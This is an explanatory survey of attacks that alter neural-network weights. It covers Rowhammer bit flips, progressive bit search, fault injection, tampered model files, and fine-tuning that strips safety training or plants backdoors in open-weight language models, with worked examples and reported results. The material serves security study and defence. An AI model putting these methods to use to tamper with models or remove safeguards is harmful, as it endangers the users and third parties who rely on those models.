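# Attacks that change a neural network's weights

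## How changing the weights differs from changing the inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers rather than written instructions. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training then sets the numbers, called weights or parameters. An image classifier may have ten million of them and a large language model hundreds of billions. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes for every input.

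An attacker can change either a network's inputs or its weights. An input attack alters what the network receives, such as a photograph or a prompt, but not the weights. *Input threats*, part of a security guide from the non-profit software-security foundation OWASP, covers any case in which someone crafts inputs to a deployed system for malicious ends. In a weight attack, someone deliberately changes a trained network's weights to make it behave as they want. The earliest attacks on neural classifiers worked through the input, according to *TamperNN* (2019), an early proposal for detecting altered models. Attacks on the model itself came later. An attacker can now flip a few stored bits in a computer's memory, edit a model file before other people download it, or train a public model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

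### The two attacks as optimisation problems

A network with weights $\theta$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x;\theta)$. Training needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer $y$, and the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises for a small increase in each weight. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can use the same mathematics, and can compute the gradient with respect to the input as easily as with respect to the weights.

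In an input attack the weights stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to one input that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)$$

The double bars measure the size of the change, and the cap $\epsilon$ keeps it small enough to escape notice. In a weight attack the inputs stay as they are. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights that raises the loss over a whole set $D$ of inputs:

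$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\theta+\Delta),\,y\big)$$

Maximising the loss produces wrong answers of any kind, so an attacker who wants one particular behaviour instead minimises the loss on that behaviour. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) formulates the problem this way, with a limit on the norm of the weight change. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds a second loss term that keeps the network's usual answers on ordinary inputs, and limits the number of changed bits instead of the norm.

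The difference also matters when training a network to withstand attack. To defend against altered inputs, the developer minimises the loss over $\theta$ while an imagined attacker maximises it over $\delta$, so each side has its own variable. When the attack alters the weights instead, both sides act on $\theta$, and *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives this as the reason the training problem is not straightforward.

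### A classifier with two weights

The smallest useful example is a classifier with two weights that takes two numbers as input. It computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, accepts the input if the score is above zero, and rejects it otherwise. With weights $w = (1, -1)$ and input $x = (0.6, 0.5)$, the score is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the classifier accepts the input.

For an input attack, the gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is $w$, so the attacker should lower the first number and raise the second. Shifting each by 0.06 gives $(0.54, 0.56)$ and a score of $-0.02$, so the classifier now rejects this input. It treats every other input as before, so the attacker has to alter a second input to make a second decision wrong.

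If $x$ stays the same and the weights change to $(1, -1.3)$, the score becomes $0.6 - 0.65 = -0.05$ and the classifier rejects the input. The change also affects other inputs. When both numbers are positive, the classifier with the old weights accepts an input if the ratio $x_1/x_2$ is above 1, but with the new weights the ratio must be above 1.3. It therefore now rejects every positive input it used to accept whose ratio is between 1 and 1.3, including the example, whose ratio is 1.2. If inputs are spread evenly over the square in which both numbers run from 0 to 1, about 11.5 per cent of them are in this range.

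The change affects only inputs inside the wedge, so someone who tests the altered classifier on $(0.9, 0.3)$ or $(0.2, 0.7)$ gets the same answers as before and has no reason to suspect tampering. With only two weights, the attacker has little control over the shape of the affected region, but with millions they have much more freedom to confine it to the inputs they want to affect. A backdoor is an extreme case, in which hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or a rare word in a prompt.

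### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Hardware stores each weight as a sequence of bits, and a bit flip changes one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The damage depends on the number format and the bit's position.

Many deployed networks use quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers (int8). In the usual encoding, two's complement, the lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, which gives the sign, is worth $-128$. The value 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is $-128 + 5 = -123$. Flipping the lowest bit instead would only change 5 to 4. The network multiplies the integer by a fixed step size to get the weight, so with a step of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes the weight from 0.05 to $-1.23$.

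Sixteen-bit floating point (FP16) works more like scientific notation. It has one sign bit, five exponent bits $E$ and ten fraction bits $F$, and for ordinary values the number is

$$\pm\, 2^{E-15} \times (1 + F/1024)$$

The value 0.75 equals $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and multiplies the weight by 65,536, to $1.5 \times 2^{15} = 49{,}152$. That bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, so flipping it always makes such a weight larger in magnitude. If the weight's magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, which the format reserves for infinity and for results that are not numbers.

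A single flip in an int8 weight can move it by at most 128 steps, while a single flip in an FP16 weight can make it large enough to swamp everything else in the layer. Int8 networks are still vulnerable, and Bai and colleagues needed only a handful of flips to attack an 8-bit image classifier. Most bits matter very little, which protects networks in practice and means that an attacker who can flip only a few bits has to know which ones to flip. In *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, Rakin (2022) flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, without much loss of accuracy.

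### Levels of access

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box (they know the whole system), grey-box (they know part of it) or black-box (they know little or nothing beyond the outputs). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses these terms and treats knowledge separately from capabilities. This separation is useful here because some attackers can change weights that they cannot read.

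Customers ordinarily have query access. Anyone with an account on a chatbot or a programming interface can send inputs and receive outputs, but they cannot see or change the weights. The provider can limit the rate of requests, log them and refuse some of them.

People who can read the weights include everyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and change), employees of the developer, and thieves. Reading the weights does not alter the model that other people use, but it strengthens input attacks because the reader can compute gradients on a private copy. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* notes that an attacker can prepare inputs this way while avoiding the provider's rate limits, access controls and detection.

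Several providers offer paying customers fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. The customer submits examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the result without seeing the weights. The provider chooses the starting model and the training settings, can screen the examples and test the outcome, and normally serves the altered model to that customer alone. Customers can still do damage despite these controls. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) lists several studies in which researchers removed a language model's safety training by fine-tuning, on their own machines for open models and through the provider's interface for closed ones.

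Some attackers who merely share hardware with the victim can flip a few bits. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which repeatedly reads rows of memory to disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits in them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker must control an unprivileged process on the machine that runs the model. Rakin's thesis describes a different attack, on cloud chips that several customers share. A malicious customer who knows nothing about the victim's model disturbs the transfer of weights from memory to the chip, so that some packets arrive twice and overwrite the ones that follow.

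An attacker who flips bits in memory faces severe limits. Only some memory cells flip, the attacker has to find where the weights are stored, and many servers use error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair or report some bit errors. Flipping bits also takes time and can produce suspicious activity in the processor's cache, which is one reason Bai and colleagues keep the number of flips low. Their threat model assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture, the weights and their location in memory, and can flip any bit precisely. Results under such generous assumptions show how fragile the network is, but they don't establish what an intruder could do on a particular machine.

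Someone who can replace the model file can rewrite every weight precisely. Tanveer lists a malicious maintainer, the holder of a compromised publishing account, and anyone who can intercept the file between a download server and the user as people who could do this. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a page in the American research organisation's AI security guide, adds insiders, stolen credentials and tampered packaging. It rates the difficulty of such attacks as moderate and their consequences as high. Tanveer's attacker still cannot observe the victim's queries or the model's responses once the model is running, and has to prepare the change without knowing what the victim will do to the file next. Many users quantize a model after downloading it, and in Tanveer's tests this rounding of the weights changed whether the trigger still produced its output.

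Full system access means control of the machine that runs the model, including its memory, files and code. Administrators have it, and so does an intruder who gains their privileges. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) studies an attacker who has already learned the network's weights from another copy of the same system and then writes into the memory of the running program. This attacker can find the weights in memory with a simple search. Even so, the attacker controls only the machines they have reached, and a large service runs the same model on many machines.

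### Persistence, reach, stealth and detection

An altered picture or prompt affects the network only when someone presents it, so the attacker must present it again to repeat the effect. A changed weight acts on all later inputs until someone restores the old value. How long the change lasts depends on where it is made. Reloading the model from a clean file removes a bit flip in working memory. A change in the file itself survives every restart and is present in each copy, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in pre-trained models outlasted further fine-tuning or additional safety training by later users. Rakin's attack on shared chips makes a short-lived change, because it corrupts the weights in transit without changing the stored ones.

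Changing the weights also usually affects more people. Most input attacks change the answers to the attacker's own queries. An important exception is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a language model later reads for someone else. A weight change reaches everyone whose requests go to the altered copy, which for a popular download may be a very large number of people in unconnected organisations. A backdoor limits the effect to inputs that carry the trigger, but, as *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) points out, an attacker sometimes can't alter the input at the time of use. The weight change can then target one natural, unaltered input.

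Input attacks are stealthier by default because they leave the network unchanged, so other users see no change in their results. A weight attacker has to preserve those results deliberately, which is the purpose of the second loss term of Bai and colleagues. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, they made the network misclassify a chosen image with 7.37 bit flips on average. The attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attack produces the intended output) was 100 per cent, and accuracy on the remaining images fell by only 0.09 per cent. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, is therefore a poor way to detect weight attacks. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes small weight changes that keep the test score almost constant but remove the network's resistance to altered inputs, which makes a later input attack easy.

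Changes to weights are easier to detect than changes to inputs, at least when the defender has a trusted copy of the weights. Comparing the weights with that copy bit by bit exposes any change, and comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) exposes nearly any change with little computation. Inputs have no such reference copy, because new inputs naturally differ from old ones. The check on the weights has to run at the right moment, however, since hashing the file on disk does not detect bits that flip later in memory.

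A check for changed weights also needs a trustworthy original to compare against. Tanveer points out that a hash from the same page as a malicious file confirms only that the file hasn't changed since the attacker made it. Legitimate fine-tuning can also look like an attack. Tanveer's rule for spotting unusual weight differences flagged a harmless fine-tuned model along with two backdoored ones. Signing proves who issued a file and attestation proves what a machine is running, but neither can show that the original weights were benign.

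### Where the standard terms put a change after deployment

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "model control" to mean an attacker's capability to control a model's parameters. For predictive systems such as classifiers, their examples are an attacker who inserts a backdoor and one who sends malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. For generative systems, they name public fine-tuning interfaces and openly accessible weights. Their glossary defines "model poisoning" as a poisoning attack that operates through model control, and poisoning attacks as interference with a model during its training stage.

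A bit flip in a model that has been in service for a year fits badly into this scheme. It is not poisoning by the glossary's definition, because training is over. The taxonomy's deployment-stage attacks are mainly evasion, which alters inputs, and privacy attacks. The taxonomy excludes attacks on the platform that runs a model, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. The glossary does include Rowhammer, but only as a way to infer secrets from memory, not to change weights. The wording is also not quite consistent, because the section on model poisoning refers to directly modifying "the trained ML model", which plainly includes changes made after deployment.

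Other classifications divide attacks differently. OWASP splits model poisoning into development-environment, supply-chain and runtime forms. Its page on runtime threats classifies "direct runtime model poisoning", the alteration of parameters inside the live system, as a conventional security threat with AI-specific consequences. Bai and colleagues put weight attacks in a separate category, which covers attacks on model parameters at deployment, alongside adversarial attacks at inference and backdoor attacks in training. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* groups bit flips, hijacked files and fine-tuning as model modification, regardless of stage.

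OWASP's placement seems the most accurate because it separates two parts of the attack that require different skills. Gaining write access to the weights involves memory chips, passwords and download servers, while choosing what to write is a machine-learning problem. A security team that doesn't understand gradients will not see why changing seven bits out of millions matters. NIST's term "model control" can cover changes at any stage, since its definition doesn't specify one. It is safer to use "model poisoning" only for changes made before release.

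A paper with "adversarial weight perturbation" in its title may be about defence or attack. The phrase began as the name of a training method, in which developers disturb the weights during training to make the network more robust. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) notes this origin and then uses the phrase for a weight change that installs a backdoor. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) also uses it for the attack, as does Rakin, who applies it to a whole class of threats.

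### Has an attacker with write access already won?

Write access is the ability to change stored weights, whether a few bits or the whole file. A common objection to studying weight attacks is that an attacker with write access has already won. On this view, whoever can rewrite a program controls what it does, so the only sensible defence is to keep attackers out, and the details of what they might write don't matter.

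An attacker who has full system access and does not mind being discovered can set all the weights to zero, but could just as well switch the service off or replace the network's outputs with false ones. Such an attack uses nothing specific to machine learning, and a more robust network would not stop it.

An attacker with only partial access, such as a neighbour on shared hardware who can flip a few bits, does not control the program and may do little damage. Rakin's 100 random flips, for example, were harmless. Success depends on which bits the attacker can reach, how the network stores its weights and whether the memory corrects errors, and a defender can influence all three. Partial access is a threat only if real attackers can flip well-chosen bits. Rakin reports bit-flip attacks with Rowhammer on an actual computer, although one working prototype does not show how many other machines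 are vulnerable.

Many attackers also need to stay hidden. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* contrasts crudely randomising the weights with training a patch that changes the network's behaviour only on particular inputs. An investigator who finds malicious code can usually read it and work out what it did, but this may be impossible with altered weights because nobody can reliably interpret what individual parameters do. A defender with a clean copy of the weights can still end the attack by loading it, but may not be able to tell which of the network's earlier decisions the attacker had corrupted.

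The objection also assumes a break-in, but a dishonest supplier doesn't need one. The victim chooses to download the file and run it on an uncompromised machine, so keeping intruders out does not help. The victim has to judge the weights themselves, usually without a clean version for comparison. RAND gives weak means of checking a model's origin as one reason such attacks have become easier.

Anyone can change the weights of their own copy of an open-weight model, so the "attacker" is often someone altering a model on their own machine. The attack targets the restrictions that the developer trained into the model, and the people at risk are third parties whom the altered model might help to harm. Vassilev and colleagues call the goal misuse enablement and the method fine-tuning circumvention. In this setting, saying that the attacker has already won means predicting that no trained-in safeguard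 can survive someone who is free to retrain the model. Researchers can test that prediction by measuring tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. They can measure it by the data, computing time and skill that an attacker needs to remove the safeguard.

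## The first attacks on parameters, 2014 to 2019

### The belief that networks tolerate damage

Researchers long expected neural networks to survive damage to their weights, because a network spreads what it has learned over many parameters and a few wrong ones should matter little. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) gives this redundancy as the usual reason for assuming that networks also tolerate deliberately caused faults. Pruning supported the same expectation, since accuracy usually declines only gradually when developers delete many of a network's weights to save memory and time.

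*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues on an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters. Random errors in as many as 2,600 of them, about one in a thousand, reduced the classifier's accuracy by no more than 5 per cent.

Random errors show the average effect of changing weights. Pruning is a milder change, because the developer removes the weights that matter least. Neither shows what happens when an attacker finds and changes the weights that matter most.

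### How Rowhammer flips a bit

An attacker who knows which weight would do the most damage still needs a way to change it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that an ordinary program could, by reading its own memory, change memory it had no permission to write to.

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes (recharges) every row of cells at least once every 64 milliseconds. All the cells in a row share a control wire. To read from a row, the chip raises the voltage on this wire, copies the whole row into a buffer and writes the charge back. It lowers the voltage before accessing another row in the same bank, a group of rows that share one buffer.

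Each time a row opens and closes, the voltage swing slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes some of their cells leak charge faster. The row the attacker keeps opening is called the aggressor, and the disturbed rows are called its victims. If a victim cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, the chip reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

Kim and colleagues' program alternated between reading two rows in the same bank. If it had read a single address repeatedly, the row would have stayed open and every read would have come from the buffer. The program also cleared the data from the processor's cache each time so that every read reached the memory chip. It needed no special privileges.

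They found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive module for which they measured a threshold, opening a row 139,000 times between refreshes was enough to cause errors, and their test equipment could open a row more than a million times in that interval. Refreshing more often prevents the errors, but the worst modules needed nearly eight times the normal rate. Error-correcting memory helps only partly, because the common type can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word but can only detect two. One of the worst modules had about 182,000 words with two vulnerable cells and more than 2,000 with three or four. If three or four bits in a word are wrong, this type of memory may not detect the error.

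### From a memory fault to an exploit

Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could take over a machine this way but did not demonstrate it. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) demonstrated two such attacks on the blog of Project Zero, a Google security team. One program escaped from Native Client, a sandbox for running untrusted code, and the other gained full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's process.

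Both exploits needed particular flips. The sandbox program could use only 13 per cent of the possible flips in the code it attacked. The same cells tend to flip again, and *RowHammer*, a later retrospective by Mutlu and Kim, describes their locations as consistently predictable. A disturbed cell also loses charge, so it almost always flips in only one direction. An attacker can therefore hammer their own memory first and record which cells flip and in which direction, a step that later researchers call templating. Seaborn and Dullien also found that hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row greatly increased the number of flips. On one fragile machine, they saw more than 25 in a single row.

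The attacker must then get the victim's data onto a weak cell. In the Linux exploit, the program returned the memory page containing the cell to the operating system when the system was likely to reuse it for a page table. Page tables record which parts of physical memory each program may use. A flip in the right entry gave the program write access to one of its own page tables, and through that to all of memory. Seaborn and Dullien tested this on a lightly loaded machine and did not know how many computers were vulnerable.

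By 2016 other researchers had extended the method to mobile devices and to cloud servers, where several customers run virtual machines on the same hardware. Hong and colleagues describe how an attacker can control where a cloud server stores a victim's data. Some servers save memory by merging identical pages from different customers into one shared copy. An attacker who holds a page identical to the victim's can arrange for the shared copy to sit on a weak cell. An ordinary write would make the system separate the two customers' pages again, but the system does not register a Rowhammer flip as a write, so the victim keeps using the corrupted page. Network weights suit this method well because they stay constant while the model runs and because anyone can download an identical copy of a public model.

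### Choosing which parameters to change

In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues asked which parameters an attacker should alter and proposed two answers. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on using faults to steal networks, calls their paper the seminal work on adversarial fault injection.

The single bias attack changes one number. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a trained constant called its bias. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has one neuron, and the class with the highest score wins. Let $z_j(x)$ be the score of class $j$ for input $x$. Raising the bias of a chosen class $t$ by $b$ raises its score by $b$ for every input, so the network now assigns $x$ to $t$ whenever

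$$z_t(x) + b > \max_{j\neq t} z_j(x)$$

Suppose a picture scores 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship. Adding 5.5 to the ship bias raises the ship score to 6.5, so the network labels the picture a ship. The same change does this to every other picture whose ship score was less than 5.5 below its highest score, and with a large enough $b$ the network labels everything a ship. The attack is simple but easy to notice, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as a method for attackers who do not need stealth.

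The attacker can also raise a bias in an earlier layer. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021), this needs a very large change and works only if the network uses ReLU, a common activation function (the non-linear step after each neuron's sum). ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a huge value passes through at full size, whereas a function with an upper limit would cap it. The attacker has less choice over which class benefits, because the later weights determine it. Liu and colleagues used a heuristic search to find this "sink class".

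Their second method, the gradient descent attack, is meant to change the answer for one input without affecting others. It works layer by layer, following the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to the parameters and making small changes to many of them. These changes barely move the scores of other inputs, so most inputs classified with a wide margin keep their labels. The attack then reduces the number of changes by repeatedly undoing the smallest one and checking that the chosen input is still misclassified.

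Liu and colleagues simulated both attacks on convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, using the small datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The first attack altered one bias. The second, the gradient descent attack, altered on the order of a thousand weights, depending on the layer. Dumont and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds of faults on a typical modern network for CIFAR-10, even after the list of weights to change has been shortened. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, report that the gradient descent attack reduced overall accuracy by 3.86 per cent on MNIST and 2.35 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 per cent for their own method under the same settings.

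Zhao and colleagues' method can redirect several chosen images at once. It looks for a change $\delta$ to the parameters $\theta$ that minimises

$$D(\delta) + G(\theta+\delta)$$

where $D$ is either the number of altered parameters or the overall size of the change, and $G$ is a penalty for each chosen image that misses its target label and each other image that loses its correct one. The number of altered parameters has no useful gradient, so the method handles $D$ and $G$ in alternating steps. It could redirect about ten images in the networks they tested. Beyond that it ran into a limit that they attribute to the network's own tolerance of faults.

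These methods were still a long way from a working attack on hardware. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can set any parameter to any value its number format allows, and they count altered parameters rather than altered bits. Changing one bias from 0.3 to a particular larger number may take a dozen bit flips, and some of those bits may be in memory cells that can't be flipped. Physical experiments had begun, but they corrupted the calculation and left the stored weights intact. According to *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues used a laser in 2018 to disturb a microcontroller as it computed activation functions, which made ReLU output zero whatever its input.

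### Every single bit, one at a time

Hong and colleagues started from what the hardware could do. They took one flip as the smallest change an attacker can make, and measured the damage from each possible flip in 19 image classifiers. All the networks stored their parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The measure of damage was the relative accuracy drop:

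$$\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits produced a drop of more than 0.1. For the eight MNIST networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter and retested the network on all the validation images. VGG16 has 138 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, so for the larger networks they used a subset of the images and flipped only the bit positions that had proved dangerous in the small ones.

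| Dataset | Networks | Bits flipped | Parameters tested | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | all 32 | all | 45–51%, and 99% in one network |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | exponent bits | all | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | top exponent bit | samples of 20,000 | 41–49% |

The ImageNet shares are conservative, because flipping other bits may also do damage. A drop of 0.1 is serious but not total. Hong and colleagues also report single flips that removed over 90 per cent of a model's accuracy, in "most" of the models according to their abstract and in all 19 according to their introduction.

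Nearly all the damage came from flips in the exponent, especially its top bit. Flipping that bit turns 0.15625 into $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, while a flip in the middle of the fraction changes the number only in the sixth decimal place. The direction of the flip mattered just as much. In a CIFAR-10 version of the classifier AlexNet, Hong and colleagues counted 1,185,964 harmful flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. Most trained weights lie between $-1$ and 1, so a flip that shrinks a weight changes it by less than 1, and flipping its sign changes it by at most 2.

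Only about half the parameters were vulnerable, because a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in a small MNIST network rose from 50 to 99 per cent. Doubling the width of the layers barely changed the share, and neither did dropout or batch normalisation. These two common training techniques keep weights small, but even a small weight becomes enormous when its top exponent bit flips.

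Hong and colleagues also found thousands of parameters in the CIFAR-10 AlexNet where a single bit flip made the network assign a chosen image to a particular wrong class while reducing overall accuracy by less than 5 per cent.

### What Rowhammer could do to these networks

To connect these results to real memory, Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks using a database of the cells that flip in 12 DRAM configurations. They had first built the steps of the attack on a physical machine, but chose simulation because they thought results from their own memory chips would not generalise.

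Hong and colleagues' first attacker knows the model and can steer bit flips to chosen places, but needs a weak memory cell at the same position within a page as a vulnerable parameter. A page has only 1,024 positions for a 32-bit number and a large network has millions of vulnerable parameters, so almost any cell that flips an exponent bit from 0 to 1 works. Finding one required hammering 4 rows on the most favourable memory, 64 at the median and 4,679 on the least favourable. At the 200 milliseconds per row they assume, the worst case takes about a quarter of an hour.

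The second attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot choose which bits to flip. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimate that flipping a random bit in the weights has at least a 1.3 per cent chance of causing serious damage. At that rate, 2,600 random flips would almost certainly ruin a floating-point network. Qin and colleagues' classifier withstood random errors, which is consistent with this estimate only if those errors changed the stored values much less than bit flips change raw 32-bit numbers.

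In simulation, the unaimed attack damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per memory configuration, with at most 300 hammering attempts per run. It succeeded in 24 runs on the most vulnerable memory and in one on the memory with the fewest usable cells, although the flip in that one run destroyed more than 99 per cent of the network's accuracy. The program crashed in 6 of the 300 total runs. However, the simulation confined the flips to the memory of the process running the network, and an attacker who cannot do that may crash something else first.

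### Why quantized networks looked safe

If enormous values cause the damage, limiting them should make a network safer, so Hong and colleagues tried capping the output of each activation function. A fixed cap of 6 reduced the vulnerable share in the ImageNet AlexNet from 47 to 3 per cent, but the network's accuracy fell from 57 to 40 per cent. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value seen in normal use reduced the vulnerable share to 5 per cent and left accuracy intact.

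Quantization, which limits how far one flip can move a weight, worked even better. Hong and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable in the floating-point version of LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser, but none were in an 8-bit version. Quantization lowered accuracy only from 99.24 to 99.03 per cent.

By 2019, the old belief in fault tolerance no longer held for floating-point networks, because flipping one well-chosen bit could ruin them. Quantized networks still seemed fault-tolerant, but the evidence was limited to one network with about 62,000 parameters, tested on an easy task with one flip at a time. An attacker using Rowhammer can often flip several bits, and *Bit Flip Attack* (Rakin, 2019) introduced progressive bit search to choose them.

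## Finding the few bits that matter, 2019 to 2021

### Why random flips barely affect a quantized network

In a quantized network, the largest weight in a layer limits how far one flip can move any of the others. Engineers usually quantize a layer by dividing its range into equal steps of size

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. With 8 bits, the largest weight is 127 steps from zero, so even a top-bit flip, at 128 steps, moves a weight by hardly more than the size of the largest weight the layer already has. Most flips do much less. Half of the eight bit positions move the weight by 8 steps or fewer, about 6 per cent of the largest weight, and each neuron adds the result to many other products.

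Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, found that a single bit flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99 per cent of the time. In Rakin's test, 100 random flips lowered an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1 per cent, whereas flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to break the floating-point version.

An attacker who can flip only a handful of bits therefore has to choose which ones. The weights of the 8-bit ResNet-18 take up about 93.5 million bits, and there are roughly $10^{94}$ ways to pick 13 of them, too many to try them all.

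### Progressive bit search

Rakin, working with Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan, treated the choice as an optimisation problem with a budget. Let $B$ be the stored bits of all the weights, $\hat B$ the same bits after the attack, and $D$ the number of places where the two differ. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\hat B}\; L\big(f(x;\hat B),t\big)-L\big(f(x;B),t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad D(\hat B,B)\le N_b$$

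Here $N_b$ is the largest number of flips allowed and $x$ is a small sample of images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The targets $t$ are the network's outputs before the attack, so the attacker needs no correct labels or training data, though they do need the weights.

The attacker pretends for a moment that each bit can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. An 8-bit weight is $w=\Delta(-128b_7+64b_6+\dots+b_0)$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to a bit is the ordinary weight gradient multiplied by what that bit is worth:

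$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=2^i\Delta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\;\;(i\le 6),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_7}=-128\,\Delta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

If a bit's gradient is positive, changing it from 0 to 1 should raise the loss, and if the gradient is negative, changing it from 1 to 0 should raise the loss. The attacker skips any bit that already has the more harmful value.

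Each round starts with a search inside every layer. The attacker ranks the layer's bits by the size of their gradients, flips the top one, runs the sample of images through the altered network, records the loss and restores the bit. After testing one bit in every layer, the attacker permanently flips the one that produced the highest loss. That flip changes all the gradients, so the next round recomputes them. The rounds continue until accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing or the budget runs out.

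A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a weight, but flipping a top bit is a large one. The attacker therefore uses gradients only to pick candidate flips, then chooses between layers by measuring the loss. Each round takes one gradient computation and one test per layer, compared with 93 million tests for an exhaustive search. The method is greedy, picking the best flip available at each step without planning ahead, so its flip counts are upper limits on the number needed.

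### One round on three-bit weights

A simple example network has one weight in each of two layers. It receives the number 1, multiplies it by $u$, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by $v$ to get a score. It accepts the input if the score is above zero. Both weights are three-bit integers whose bits are worth $-4$, 2 and 1. With $u=2$ (010) and $v=3$ (011), the score is 6.

Suppose accepting is correct, and let the loss be the negative of the score, so it starts at $-6$. The gradient of the loss is $-3$ for $u$ and $-2$ for $v$. Multiplying these gradients by the place value of each bit gives the bit gradients.

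| Weight | Bit worth | Current bit | Bit gradient | Would a flip raise the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | −4 | 0 | +12 | yes |
| $u$ | 2 | 1 | −6 | yes |
| $u$ | 1 | 0 | −3 | no |
| $v$ | −4 | 0 | +8 | yes |
| $v$ | 2 | 1 | −4 | yes |
| $v$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | yes |

The top bit is the candidate in both layers. Flipping it in $u$ gives 110, or $-2$, which ReLU turns into zero, so the score drops to 0. The loss rises by 6, half the increase estimated from the gradient. Flipping the top bit of $v$ gives 111, or $-1$. The score becomes $2\times(-1)=-2$, the loss rises by 8, and the network rejects the input. The attacker restores $u$ and keeps the flip in $v$, although the gradient estimate was larger for $u$.

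### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

Rakin used progressive bit search to attack an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Thirteen bit flips reduced its top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first choice is right) from 69.5 to 0.1 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. The floating-point version scored 69.8 per cent before the attack. The median over five trials was 17 flips for AlexNet and 11 each for the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so extra parameters did not protect the ResNets.

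The CIFAR-10 tests covered four ResNets with 8-, 6- and 4-bit weights. The attack took between 6 and 50 bit flips to reduce accuracy below 11 per cent, when random guessing gives 10 per cent, and 49 of the 60 trials took 20 or fewer. The count varied considerably with the images the attacker sampled. One 4-bit network failed after 14 flips in one trial and 50 in another.

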